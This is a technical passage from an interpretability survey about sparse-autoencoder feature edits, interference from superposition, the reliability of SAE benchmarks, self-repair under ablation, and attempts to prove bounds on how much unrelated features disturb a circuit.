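The difficulty is smaller if the target should not affect the behaviour of interest. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf edited the names of people in arithmetic problems. Whether the person writing letters is called Mike or Jason should not change how many pages he writes, so a wrong answer caused by the swap would be an off-target effect.

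They also tested whether reducing overlap makes edits cleaner. They started from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time, and fine-tuned it on mathematical questions with a penalty on the squared overlaps between decoder directions. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26 and fine-tuned the model around it by training small additions to the model's weights. All information at that layer passes through the SAE, with no reconstruction error added back. They did this once for each penalty strength: 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They also derived an upper bound on spillover in terms of the average squared overlap.

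The main test covered 30 problems and used latents for 12 male first names. Each edit set the original name's latent to zero wherever that name appeared and added the latent for another name at value 200. Trying every ordered pair of names on each problem gave 3,960 edits. The new name appeared in 62.2 per cent of answers without the penalty and in 74.9 per cent at the strongest penalty. The share of correct answers didn't differ significantly.

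Two further measures compare the edited and unedited answers. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the unedited answer's tokens that also appear, in the same order, in the edited one, so higher is better. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often the model used each latent in the two answers, and lower is better. The smaller tests used five animals (about 320 edits) and five places (about 140 edits). Brackets show 95 per cent intervals.

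| Swapped | Penalty | ROUGE-L recall | Divergence in latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0 | 0.763 [0.756, 0.771] | 0.222 [0.219, 0.225] |
| | 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 [0.739, 0.750] | 0.254 [0.252, 0.257] |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 [0.723, 0.735] | 0.235 [0.232, 0.239] |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 [0.766, 0.779] | 0.214 [0.211, 0.217] |
| Animals | 0 | 0.761 [0.741, 0.774] | 0.259 [0.248, 0.272] |
| | 10⁻⁶ | 0.793 [0.780, 0.804] | 0.243 [0.233, 0.252] |
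| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.797 [0.785, 0.809] | 0.229 [0.220, 0.241] |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.819 [0.803, 0.835] | 0.246 [0.234, 0.259] |
| Places | 0 | 0.898 [0.879, 0.914] | 0.236 [0.202, 0.269] |
| | 10⁻⁶ | 0.894 [0.867, 0.923] | 0.246 [0.214, 0.276] |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.871 [0.843, 0.893] | 0.251 [0.220, 0.278] |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.894 [0.879, 0.905] | 0.182 [0.167, 0.198] |

Overlap fell with each increase in the penalty, but ROUGE-L and divergence did not improve steadily. For names, both were worse at the two intermediate strengths than with no penalty, and the gain in ROUGE-L at the strongest penalty is borderline. For animals, ROUGE-L rose at every step, but divergence was lowest at a penalty of 10⁻⁵. For places, divergence improved only at the strongest penalty, and ROUGE-L did not improve. The paper's text reports a significant ROUGE-L gain for places, but its tables show that gain for animals.

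The intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers computed them over all the edits, but the 3,960 name edits come from only 30 problems and the place edits from seven. With one training run per penalty, the intervals also leave out variation between runs, which could explain the uneven pattern. The dictionary with the strongest penalty used only about two thirds as many latents as the one with no penalty, so overlap wasn't the only thing that changed.

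A second experiment, on Llama 3.2 1B, supports the main finding about names. The new name appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the old name remained less often at the two strongest penalties. Together, the experiments suggest that a strong enough penalty makes some edits moderately cleaner. They don't measure interference in the original Gemma model, because fine-tuning changed that model. Even a perfect swap would change some tokens and latents, and the tables have no row for a random edit of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the remaining divergence is due to interference.

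### Scores meant to measure isolation

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes two scores based on similar experiments. Both use probes to detect off-target effects, so neither measures the model's own output.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a probe for each of several classes, such as professions. The researcher removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. The score is the targeted probe's loss minus the average loss of the others. If the targeted "nurse" probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15. TPP reduces the matrix of losses across targeted classes and probes to one number. A targeted loss of 5 points with no loss elsewhere gives the same score as a targeted loss of 30 with an average loss of 25 elsewhere, although only the first edit is well isolated.

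Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. In an example from *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so a probe for profession also learns to use gender. The researcher removes the latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on balanced data. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) specifies that the probe is not retrained after the ablation. The score is

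(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base and A_abl are the biased probe's accuracy before and after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data. If these are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.4.

### Chanin's audit

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests whether such scores are repeatable and whether they track dictionary quality. Chanin first ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. When TPP removed 50 latents, its mean score was 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021, or 23 per cent of the mean. If two dictionaries were tested once each, their scores would have to differ by at least 0.083, nearly the whole mean score, for the difference to be reliable. At the standard setting of 10 latents, the standard deviation was 39 per cent of the mean, and the highest figure in the full tables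 is 42 per cent. SCR varied less, at 4.4 per cent with 10 latents.

When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained. Taken at face value, this would mean that training made the dictionaries worse, which is another reason for caution about the scores. SCR also fell during training for two of four dictionaries at its standard setting of 10 latents.

Chanin then trained 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench, where the true directions are known, and compared each dictionary's score with how closely its directions matched the true ones. The table gives rank correlations, in which 1 means the score orders the dictionaries correctly and −1 means it orders them in reverse.

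| Latents removed | TPP | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.03 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| 500 | 0.60 | −0.64 |

SCR looks reasonable when it removes 10 latents, but even at this setting it ranked an oracle dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. Chanin built the oracle from the 4,096 most frequent true directions, with an encoder that returned their exact values. One possible reason for the low ranking is that an exact dictionary can represent the unwanted property in one or two latents, so removing ten also removes useful information. Across variants of the synthetic data, the correlation for SCR at this setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

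Chanin recommends against using either score to evaluate SAEs, although both respond to large errors in the directions. When he shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary, SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero, while automated interpretability stayed at 0.79 because it depends only on when latents fire. The score for changing one fact about a city without disturbing others also fell, from 0.70 to 0.29. It varied by only 0.2 per cent between seeds, less than any other editing score, but he couldn't check it against known directions because the synthetic data contain no cities.

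### When later layers compensate

Even a well-designed ablation can underestimate a component's influence because later layers may compensate for its absence (self-repair). McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in the language model Chinchilla 7B using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts and compared the direct and total effects on the most likely token.

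In most cases the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. Other attention layers sometimes promoted the token more strongly after the ablation. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

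Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon when ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

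Part of this repair requires no response from later heads or neurons. Models divide the residual stream by a scale S, proportional to its length, before computing the logits. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so dividing by the new scale S′ amplifies everything that remains. The logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

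In an off-target matrix, rescaling can also create effects unrelated to overlap. If removing a target shortens the stream, the inputs to all later bystanders grow slightly. Freezing the scale at its original value prevents this. Comparing results with and without freezing shows how much of each entry comes from rescaling.

There is less evidence about self-repair for individual features. *From Correlation to Cause* removed fifteen name latents from GPT-2, and the model still chose the right name on 98 per cent of prompts. The model may have compensated, but other latents, or the part of the activations that the latents don't explain, may also have carried the names already.

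### Edits outside the normal range

An ablation can produce an activation that no input would produce, so the model's response may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. Zero ablation of attention heads is especially risky because it can greatly change the length of the residual stream vector. Rushing and Nanda found that, on the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, zero ablation reduced the scale every time, while resample ablation did so about 91 per cent of the time. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

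Insertions have a similar problem because the researcher has to choose a value. The animal swaps in *Superposition Without Interference* show the trade-off. These are the results at the strongest penalty:

| Inserted value | Old animal remains | New animal appears | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.4% | 48.7% | 78.4% |
| 50 | 2.8% | 91.2% | 71.6% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 93.4% | 72.5% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 67.8% | 66.2% |

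At an inserted value of 10, the old animal often remained even though its latent was set to zero, so the model must have gotten the information from elsewhere. At 500, the edit was too strong to insert the new animal reliably. In the Llama experiment, the researchers settled on 20 instead of 200, so a value that suits one model may not suit another.

A researcher should repeat each edit at several strengths, including values that the latent takes on ordinary text. Interference through a linear readout grows in proportion to the edit. If a feature that wasn't edited hardly changes at normal strengths and then changes abruptly at higher ones, the effect may come from a threshold or from pushing the model into a state that ordinary text doesn't produce.

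### Why single ablations do not add up

Suppose a behaviour works as long as either of two components is present. Removing either one alone has no effect, so the effects of the single ablations add up to zero, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Thresholds produce a similar result. If a latent switches on at 1.0 and its input is 1.2, removing one contribution of 0.15 leaves it on, but removing two of that size switches it off.

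*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared removing attention heads one at a time with removing them together on GPT-2's name-completion task. Some heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over when those heads are missing. The intact model favoured the right name by 2.57 logits. Removing eleven primary and backup heads one at a time lowered this margin by a total of 0.67, while removing them together lowered it by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the single effects added up to roughly the joint effect. Single removals therefore understate the joint effect mainly among components that can substitute for one another, and a random sample of combinations could miss this.

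*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a way to measure the same problem for SAE latents. The researcher keeps random subsets of latents, records the behaviour for each subset and fits a model in which every latent has a fixed effect. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that this model can't explain. In the example with two interchangeable components, if each is present half the time, the residual is one third. A second fit that includes pairs of latents shows how much of the residual comes from pairs and how much from larger groups.

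Testing every combination of latents directly is impossible for a large dictionary. A dictionary with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs and far more groups of three or more. Researchers can narrow the search to latents that are active together and feed the same component, but this leaves other groups untested.

### What a sample of ablations can establish

Ablating a feature on a random sample of text can give an estimate of the edit's average effect, with a confidence interval. It can also give an upper bound on how often large effects occur. If no effect above a chosen size appears on a million independently sampled tokens, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that such effects occur on fewer than about three tokens in a million. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the effective sample is usually smaller than the token count. The bound applies only to text from the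 same source, and it doesn't limit how large the effect could be on tokens that weren't sampled.

Small effects from single ablations can't establish a disturbance bound, because individually harmless contributions may add up and self-repair may have hidden some of them. Ablations are more useful for deciding which features a circuit analysis must include. They can also help identify inputs on which a proposed bound might fail. To refute the bound, a researcher must find an input in the set that produces a disturbance larger than the bound in the unedited model, because editing may create activations that no input can produce.

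## Whether measured interference can be bounded in a proof

Sampled ablations can't establish a bound on the disturbance, so a proof has to start from facts that hold on every input in the set, such as the model's weights, the overlaps between directions and a limit on how many features can be active at once. The resulting bound B must also be small enough to be useful. For example, if a component should switch on when its feature has value 1, and its input must exceed 0.5 for that to happen, B has to be below 0.5.

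A circuit usually spans several layers, so the proof also has to track the disturbance through later layers. Suppose a disturbance in the input to each later sublayer can change that sublayer's output by up to 0.2 times the disturbance's size. The residual stream keeps the old disturbance and adds the new one, so the bound grows by a factor of 1.2 at every sublayer. Halfway through a 26-layer model, 13 layers remain with two sublayers each, and 1.2²⁶ is about 114. The bound for a disturbance of 0.1 at that point would therefore be about 11 at the output, even if in practice the disturbance always fades.

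### Multiplying coherence by the number of active features

The simplest bound on interference uses the coherence μ and the maximum number of active features, k. If feature values lie between −1 and 1 and all directions have length one, each active feature adds at most μ to the readout of another feature, so the total interference is at most kμ. When the feature being read is itself active, at most k − 1 others contribute, so the bound is (k − 1)μ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use the kμ bound in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* to show how many features a linear readout can recover.

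The table applies the bound to 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the Gemma 2 2B dictionary used in the name-swapping experiments. The first row uses the Welch bound, the lowest coherence that any dictionary of this size can have.

| | Coherence | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, lowest possible coherence | 0.0205 | 0.41 | 2.05 |
| Bound, random directions | 0.13–0.14 | 2.6–2.8 | 13–14 |
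| Typical interference, random directions | | 0.09 | 0.21 |

If features are either off or on at value 1, a threshold always separates active from inactive features when kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, or equivalently (2k − 1)μ < 1. This allows up to 24 active features at the lowest possible coherence but only 4 with random directions. *Superposition Without Interference* restates a classical theorem that, under the same condition, no two different combinations of up to k features produce the same activation. The dictionaries described so far mostly have an L0 between 20 and 160, so nearly all of them have too many active features for the bound to give any guarantee.

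The bound is loose because it assumes that every active feature has the largest overlap in the dictionary. If any k features can be active together, the sum of a feature's k largest overlaps is the exact worst case for that feature. For random directions, this sum is about 1.6 at k = 20 and 7.2 at k = 100. Improving on these figures requires information about which features occur together.

Sampling would almost certainly miss this worst case, because with random directions, a random set of 20 features produces interference above 1 less than once in 10²⁴ tries. The large gap between typical and guaranteed interference is therefore mostly real. It comes from a few extremely unfavourable combinations, which the proof has to rule out or allow for.

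The bound is worse in practice for two more reasons. Features with values above 1 contribute in proportion to their values, so the bound becomes μ times the sum of the active features' absolute values. The unexplained remainder also needs its own bound, since it can contribute more than a full-strength feature if it points along the reading direction.

### Choosing better reading vectors

Coherence compares feature directions with one another, but a component reads along its own vector. Garg and colleagues show how different the two comparisons can be. They start with nearly perpendicular directions and add the same long vector to every feature direction. They then add a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every reading vector. The feature directions now point almost the same way, so their coherence is close to 1, but each reading vector still responds almost entirely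 to its own feature.

A proof should therefore use the overlaps between a component's reading vector and the feature directions. High coherence alone doesn't rule out a useful bound. But the construction depends on long vectors. If the feature directions and reading vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the readout is accurate, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular.

Better reading vectors help only up to a point. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout that recovers every combination of k features to within a fixed tolerance needs a number of dimensions at least proportional to

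(k² / log k) × log(d/k)

where d is the number of features. A width proportional to k² log d is enough.

Their proof shows that any layer that is too narrow has k features that produce an error above the tolerance ε when active together. It uses a square table of how strongly each reading vector responds to each feature. The diagonal entries are close to 1 because each reading vector has to detect its own feature, but the table's rank is at most the number of dimensions. Such a low-rank table can't have tiny entries everywhere off the diagonal, so every large enough group of features must contain a pair with a response above ε/k in absolute value. Counting these pairs shows that some reading vector responds this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating the corresponding k features together produces an error above ε.

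The quadratic dependence on k makes the required number of dimensions large. For a tolerance of 0.5 and 20 active features, the construction with random directions needs about 71,000 dimensions to store 65,536 features, more than if every feature had its own dimension. Superposition saves dimensions only with many more features. A billion features, for example, would need about 133,000 dimensions.

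The lower bound includes an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a minimum width for a particular model. Its conditions also exclude tolerances below 0.78 for 20 active features out of 65,536. A simpler argument gives a numerical bound on interference. The square of the sum of the table's diagonal entries is at most its rank times the sum of all its squared entries. If every reading vector returns its own feature at full strength, the average squared response to other features is therefore at least 0.0205², as in the Welch bound. So at least one feature has a worst case of 0.41 or more at k = 20, whichever reading vectors the model uses.

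A threshold or a ReLU doesn't remove the quadratic dependence. Neither function ever decreases, so if a neuron's output is always higher when a feature is present than when it is absent, its input must be higher too. The linear part of the readout therefore has to separate the two cases by itself. Methods that search for the sparsest combination of features matching an activation need a width proportional only to k log(d/k), but a neuron can't do this search in one step because it takes only one weighted sum of its inputs.

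### A theorem about edits

*Superposition Without Interference* contains a theorem that uses average overlap to limit the side effects of an edit. It assumes that the model reads each feature with a simple dot product and that a matrix A converts the readouts into logits. The ideal output applies A to the true feature values instead. The edit adds δ to one feature, and the theorem compares the model's output probabilities with the ideal ones:

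average squared distance ≤ ½ ‖A‖² (d − 1) μ̄ (kσ² + δ²)

Here μ̄ is the average squared overlap, σ² is the variance of an active feature's value, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The average is over inputs and the choice of edited feature. This form of the theorem also assumes that the k active features are chosen at random and have independent values with mean zero.

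The factor (d − 1)μ̄ is at least (d − m)/m, where m is the number of dimensions. For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, this minimum is about 27, and no orthogonality penalty can reduce it. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is at most 2, which occurs when each puts all its probability on a different token. The theorem is therefore informative at this size only if ‖A‖²(kσ² + δ²) is below 0.146.

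This condition excludes most edits of interest. The edit changes the logits by a vector of length at most ‖A‖δ, which the condition requires to be below 0.38, so it can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.7. Replacing "Mike" with "Jason" in an answer requires a much larger change.

The proof can be tightened a little. It bounds the squared length of a sum of two vectors by twice the sum of their squared lengths. If the feature values average zero, the cross term also averages zero, so the factor of two is unnecessary. Removing it halves the bound, but an edit could still change the odds by a factor of only about 2.1. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf report that the bound is not tight even in their numerical check, where 12 features share 8 dimensions and the overlap factor can be as low as 0.8.

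Changing the assumptions improves the bound more than tightening the algebra does. A bound that uses the norm ‖A‖ allows for interference on any feature to reach the output through the most sensitive direction. But a circuit that reads only 20 features is affected only by interference on those 20 readouts. Counting only those readouts lowers the expected total squared interference at k = 20 from about 550 to 0.17, if features have variance 1 and each readout has an average amount of interference. So a theorem about a circuit's own inputs could be informative even though one about the whole output isn't.

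A narrower task can also reduce the overlap factor. If only 3,000 features can be active and the readout ignores the rest, the minimum factor drops from 27 to 0.3, though random directions would still give 1.3. A better readout might also help. The SAEs in the experiments use trained encoders and keep only the 20 largest latent values, which can remove many false readings, but the theorem doesn't cover these SAEs.

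Even an informative version of the theorem would limit only the average squared distance. If that average is at most 0.02, then at most a tenth of the cases have a squared distance of 0.2 or more. The theorem doesn't identify those cases or limit how large their distances are, so it doesn't give a disturbance bound.

### Attacks and superposition

The worst combination of features might not correspond to any text a person could write. Research on adversarial examples gives some idea of whether attackers can reach unfavourable combinations. Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition, and Stevinson and colleagues make a related argument in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, reduces superposition.

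Elimadi (2026) tried to explain this last result in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Half of the training loss came from clean inputs and half from attacked ones. The attack changed each input by about a tenth of the average input's length, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. Networks trained this way represented fewer features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested. The features they dropped tended to have more harmful interference than those they kept.

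In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with the strong ones 30 times larger. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding features that don't survive an attack.

The second experiment makes this outcome almost inevitable. The strong features determine most of an input's length, so a perturbation of a tenth of that length is at least about five times as large as an active weak feature. No network could reliably reconstruct weak features under such an attack. The measure of superposition, which is the total squared length of the feature directions divided by the number of dimensions, is also indirect. It falls when the directions get shorter, even if the angles between them stay the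 same.

The mixed results of Bereska and colleagues on image classifiers also show that robust networks do not always have less superposition.

These experiments don't measure how much interference an attacker could cause in a language model. An attacker who can change only the text has less freedom than one who can set feature values directly, so the worst case could be far below 1.6. Showing this would require a proof about which combinations of feature values the earlier layers can produce.

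### How small errors become large bounds

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens to unexplained error in a complete proof. The study uses 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP, and its residual stream has 32 dimensions for 64 possible tokens, so the token directions have to overlap. The models are right on about 99.9 per cent of inputs.

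The attention head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to write programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. Where the explanation leaves something out, the programs use the least favourable value, which is a worst-case ablation. The table compares several of these programs.

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
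|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Separate the model's paths, check combinations of three tokens | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Check only combinations of two tokens | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without tracking shared variables | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Also simplify the direct path from the last token to the output | 63.3% | 2²¹ |
| The same, using only singular values to bound errors | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

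All these figures describe the same models, so they differ only because the proofs differ. The direct path from the last token to the output has almost no effect on the models' answers, but a crude bound on the error from simplifying it lowers the guarantee from 63 per cent to nearly zero.

Tracking shared variables makes a large difference because it preserves cancellation. Suppose one part of the model contributes y and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 1. Their sum is always zero. If the proof minimizes each part separately, it gets 0 for the first and −1 for the second, so its lower bound on the sum is −1. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the part of one contribution that depends only on the shared variable into the other before bounding them separately.

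The same technique could help with the newline latent in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Treating the inputs it receives from position, directly and through attention, as a single term would preserve their near-cancellation.

Errors with no known structure are the hardest to control. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, which has one dominant pattern about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with that pattern causes only a small error. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix separately, which also leaves a small error in each. But allowing for the worst way these errors could combine made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial.

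Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors don't combine this badly, but a short proof is meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that networks often have no short, understandable reason why their errors don't compound. If so, the problem would be much worse in a deep language model, which has many more of these matrix products, as well as MLPs and normalization.

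*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation by the tightness and length of the resulting proof. It cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further work on the method. A weak guarantee is still informative because it may point to a part of the model that the explanation gets wrong, but it can also come from a loose proof of a correct explanation, as the shared-variable example shows.

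### Removing errors between layers

Errors don't have to accumulate with depth. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes networks that Hänni and colleagues designed to compute logical functions in superposition. These networks alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors. Another design, by Adler and Shavit, applies a threshold after each stage.

Thresholding works well for features that are either 0 or 1. Suppose a pair of ReLU neurons outputs 0 for readouts below 0.45 and 1 for readouts above 0.55, and rises linearly in between. Any interference smaller than 0.45 is then removed, and the next layer starts with exact values. The certificate of 0.41 at the lowest possible coherence would just meet this condition, but the worst case of 1.6 for random directions would not.

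This correction also takes many neurons. An MLP in a model with 2,304 dimensions typically has about 9,200 neurons, so with two neurons per feature it could correct only about 4,600 features. The designed networks use neurons more efficiently, but they are built for specific tasks. To use the same argument for a trained model, a researcher would have to find its thresholds and prove that the interference stays within their limits. Features with a continuous range of values are harder still, because a threshold can't distinguish a small value from an error.

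### Putting the whole network in the verifier

Hadad and colleagues' condition for circuits needs no separate disturbance bound, because they give the verifier both the circuit and the full model. They join a copy of the circuit to the model, give each its own input, and replace the components outside the circuit with the model's activations.

This approach automatically accounts for which activations can occur together. If two features are never active on the same input in the region, the exact problem never combines them, although a verifier that uses approximations may still allow some impossible combinations. The basic version tests the circuit on a fixed list of reference inputs while the rest of the network varies. Hadad and colleagues can also let both inputs vary in a single query.

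The verifier has to handle the whole network, so this method loses the main advantage of proving something about one circuit alone. The experiments use small image classifiers. Finding a circuit also requires many queries, since a simple search runs the verifier once for each component it tries to remove. For a network with 65,536 components, a binary search would need only about 16 queries, but it guarantees only that removing at least one component would break the circuit, so many of the others could still be unnecessary.

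### Restricting the inputs

A narrower set of inputs reduces the number of features that can interfere. The table below gives the worst-case interference for one readout when any 20 features from a given list can be active together. It assumes random directions in 2,304 dimensions and feature values between −1 and 1.

| Features that can be active | Worst-case interference |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.6 |
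| 5,000 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.33 |

Shortening the list of possible features lowers the worst case slowly, because even a list of 500 random directions contains 20 with fairly large overlaps. Reducing the number of features active at once works better. With only 5 active, the worst case over all 65,536 features is about 0.44. A proof about short texts on a narrow subject might be able to use both reductions.

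The researcher still has to prove that the other features are inactive, which may be as hard as the original problem because it is a claim about the earlier layers. The exception is a set of inputs small enough to test completely, such as the 10,000 addition problems in *Circuit Tracing*. Running the model on all of them gives the exact largest interference, including any contribution from the unexplained remainder. The guarantee covers only those 10,000 prompts and may not hold if a prompt is reworded.

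### Using known relations between features

If a researcher knows which features exclude one another or which values have a limited total, they can find the worst case by maximizing the sum of the contributions subject to these constraints. When the constraints are linear, standard software can solve this problem exactly, and the solution is the combination of values that produces the bound.

Constraints on which features can be active together lower the worst case much only if they exclude the particular combinations whose contributions add up, even if they rule out many others. Suppose the 65,536 features fall into 20 equal groups and only one feature in each group can be active. This rules out nearly all sets of 20 features. But with random directions, the worst case falls only from 1.61 to about 1.57, because nearly every group contains at least one feature with a large overlap.

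A proof can also use relations between features to preserve helpful cancellation. If "December" always occurs with another feature whose contribution has the opposite sign, the proof can bound the two together. More generally, it can calculate the joint effect of the most important groups of features exactly and use a crude bound for everything else. Calculating joint effects takes more computation. In the compact proofs, checking combinations of three tokens gave a 95 per cent guarantee but took about 16 times as many operations as checking combinations of two.

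This approach makes the bound depend partly on the data unless the researcher can prove the relations between features. If two features never occur together in a large sample, that is evidence about ordinary text, but it doesn't rule out other inputs where they do, and an attacker would look for those. Proving that two features are exclusive may be easy for token identities, since each position contains exactly one token, but it is much harder for properties that the model infers from context.

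### Training a network with less interference

Developers could train a model that is easier to prove things about instead of finding a better proof for an existing one. For example, they could penalize overlaps between features during training. The penalty in *Superposition Without Interference* didn't significantly change accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, but the models were fine-tuned for that subject, so the same penalty might reduce a general model's accuracy more.

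The penalty is also poorly matched to a worst-case bound. It sums squared overlaps over random groups of 1,024 features, so a few large overlaps can remain if most are small. A penalty on each feature's largest overlaps would target the certificate more directly. No penalty could bring the certificate below 0.41 for 20 active features at this size. Going lower requires fewer features, more dimensions or greater sparsity.

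Another option is to train with sparse weights, so that each component receives input from only a few others. If a component has 20 incoming connections and each can contribute at most 0.02, the total disturbance is at most 0.4, so a proof need not consider thousands of overlapping features. Beyond some point, however, making the weights sparser must reduce what the network can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, computing n features requires a number of parameters at least proportional to n log n.

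A simple diagram of a sparse network isn't enough for a proof either, because researchers who remove the rest of the network to obtain a small circuit still have to show that the circuit and the full network agree. The image-classifier circuits that failed Hadad and colleagues' tests had looked adequate when the rest of the network was set to zero or to its average.

Pruning an existing model has the same limitation. The one-layer language model kept nearly all its performance without its least effective virtual weights, but that performance was averaged over text. A proof about the pruned model would apply to the original only with a separate bound on the difference between them. Training and pruning therefore both replace the original model with a simpler one, which may lose some of its capabilities. Either approach is most useful if developers deploy the simpler model.

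### Accepting a statistical guarantee

The quadratic dependence on k disappears if a proof can ignore a small fraction of cases. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a fixed set of k active features with random directions. Without noise, the interference on all d readouts stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the width m satisfies

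m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure. The width is proportional to k rather than k² because contributions with random signs mostly cancel.

For 20 active features among 65,536 in 2,304 dimensions, a failure probability of 1 per cent gives an interference limit of 0.53. This is much lower than the certificate of 2.6 to 2.8 for random directions, but slightly too large for a threshold of 0.5. With 100 active features, the limit is 1.19.

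A circuit needs to control interference only on the readouts it uses, not on every readout in the dictionary. For a circuit with 20 readouts and an allowed failure probability of 1 per cent, the same argument gives a limit of 0.38 at k = 20, which would be small enough. Reducing the allowed failure probability to one in a million raises the limit to 0.55, which would be too large.

Vompa checked the theory by generating random directions, with 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions and 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. A closely related Gaussian estimate matched the observed failure rate well when failures were rare. There were enough trials to test failure rates down to about 0.25 per cent, but estimating much lower rates would require more trials or reliance on the theory.

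The main difficulty is the assumption of random directions. A trained model has one fixed set of directions, and the contributions of related features can add up instead of cancelling, as in the baseball example. Vompa's guarantee also assumes that noise is independent of the features, but the unexplained remainder isn't, since Shi and colleagues, among others, describe a substantial part of it as predictable from the activation.

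A researcher can avoid these assumptions by measuring the complete disturbance, including the effects of correlated features and the remainder, on sampled text. As with ablations, this bounds only how often the disturbance exceeds B on text from the same source. If an attacker chooses the input, the rarity of failures in ordinary text doesn't matter, because the attacker needs to find only one.
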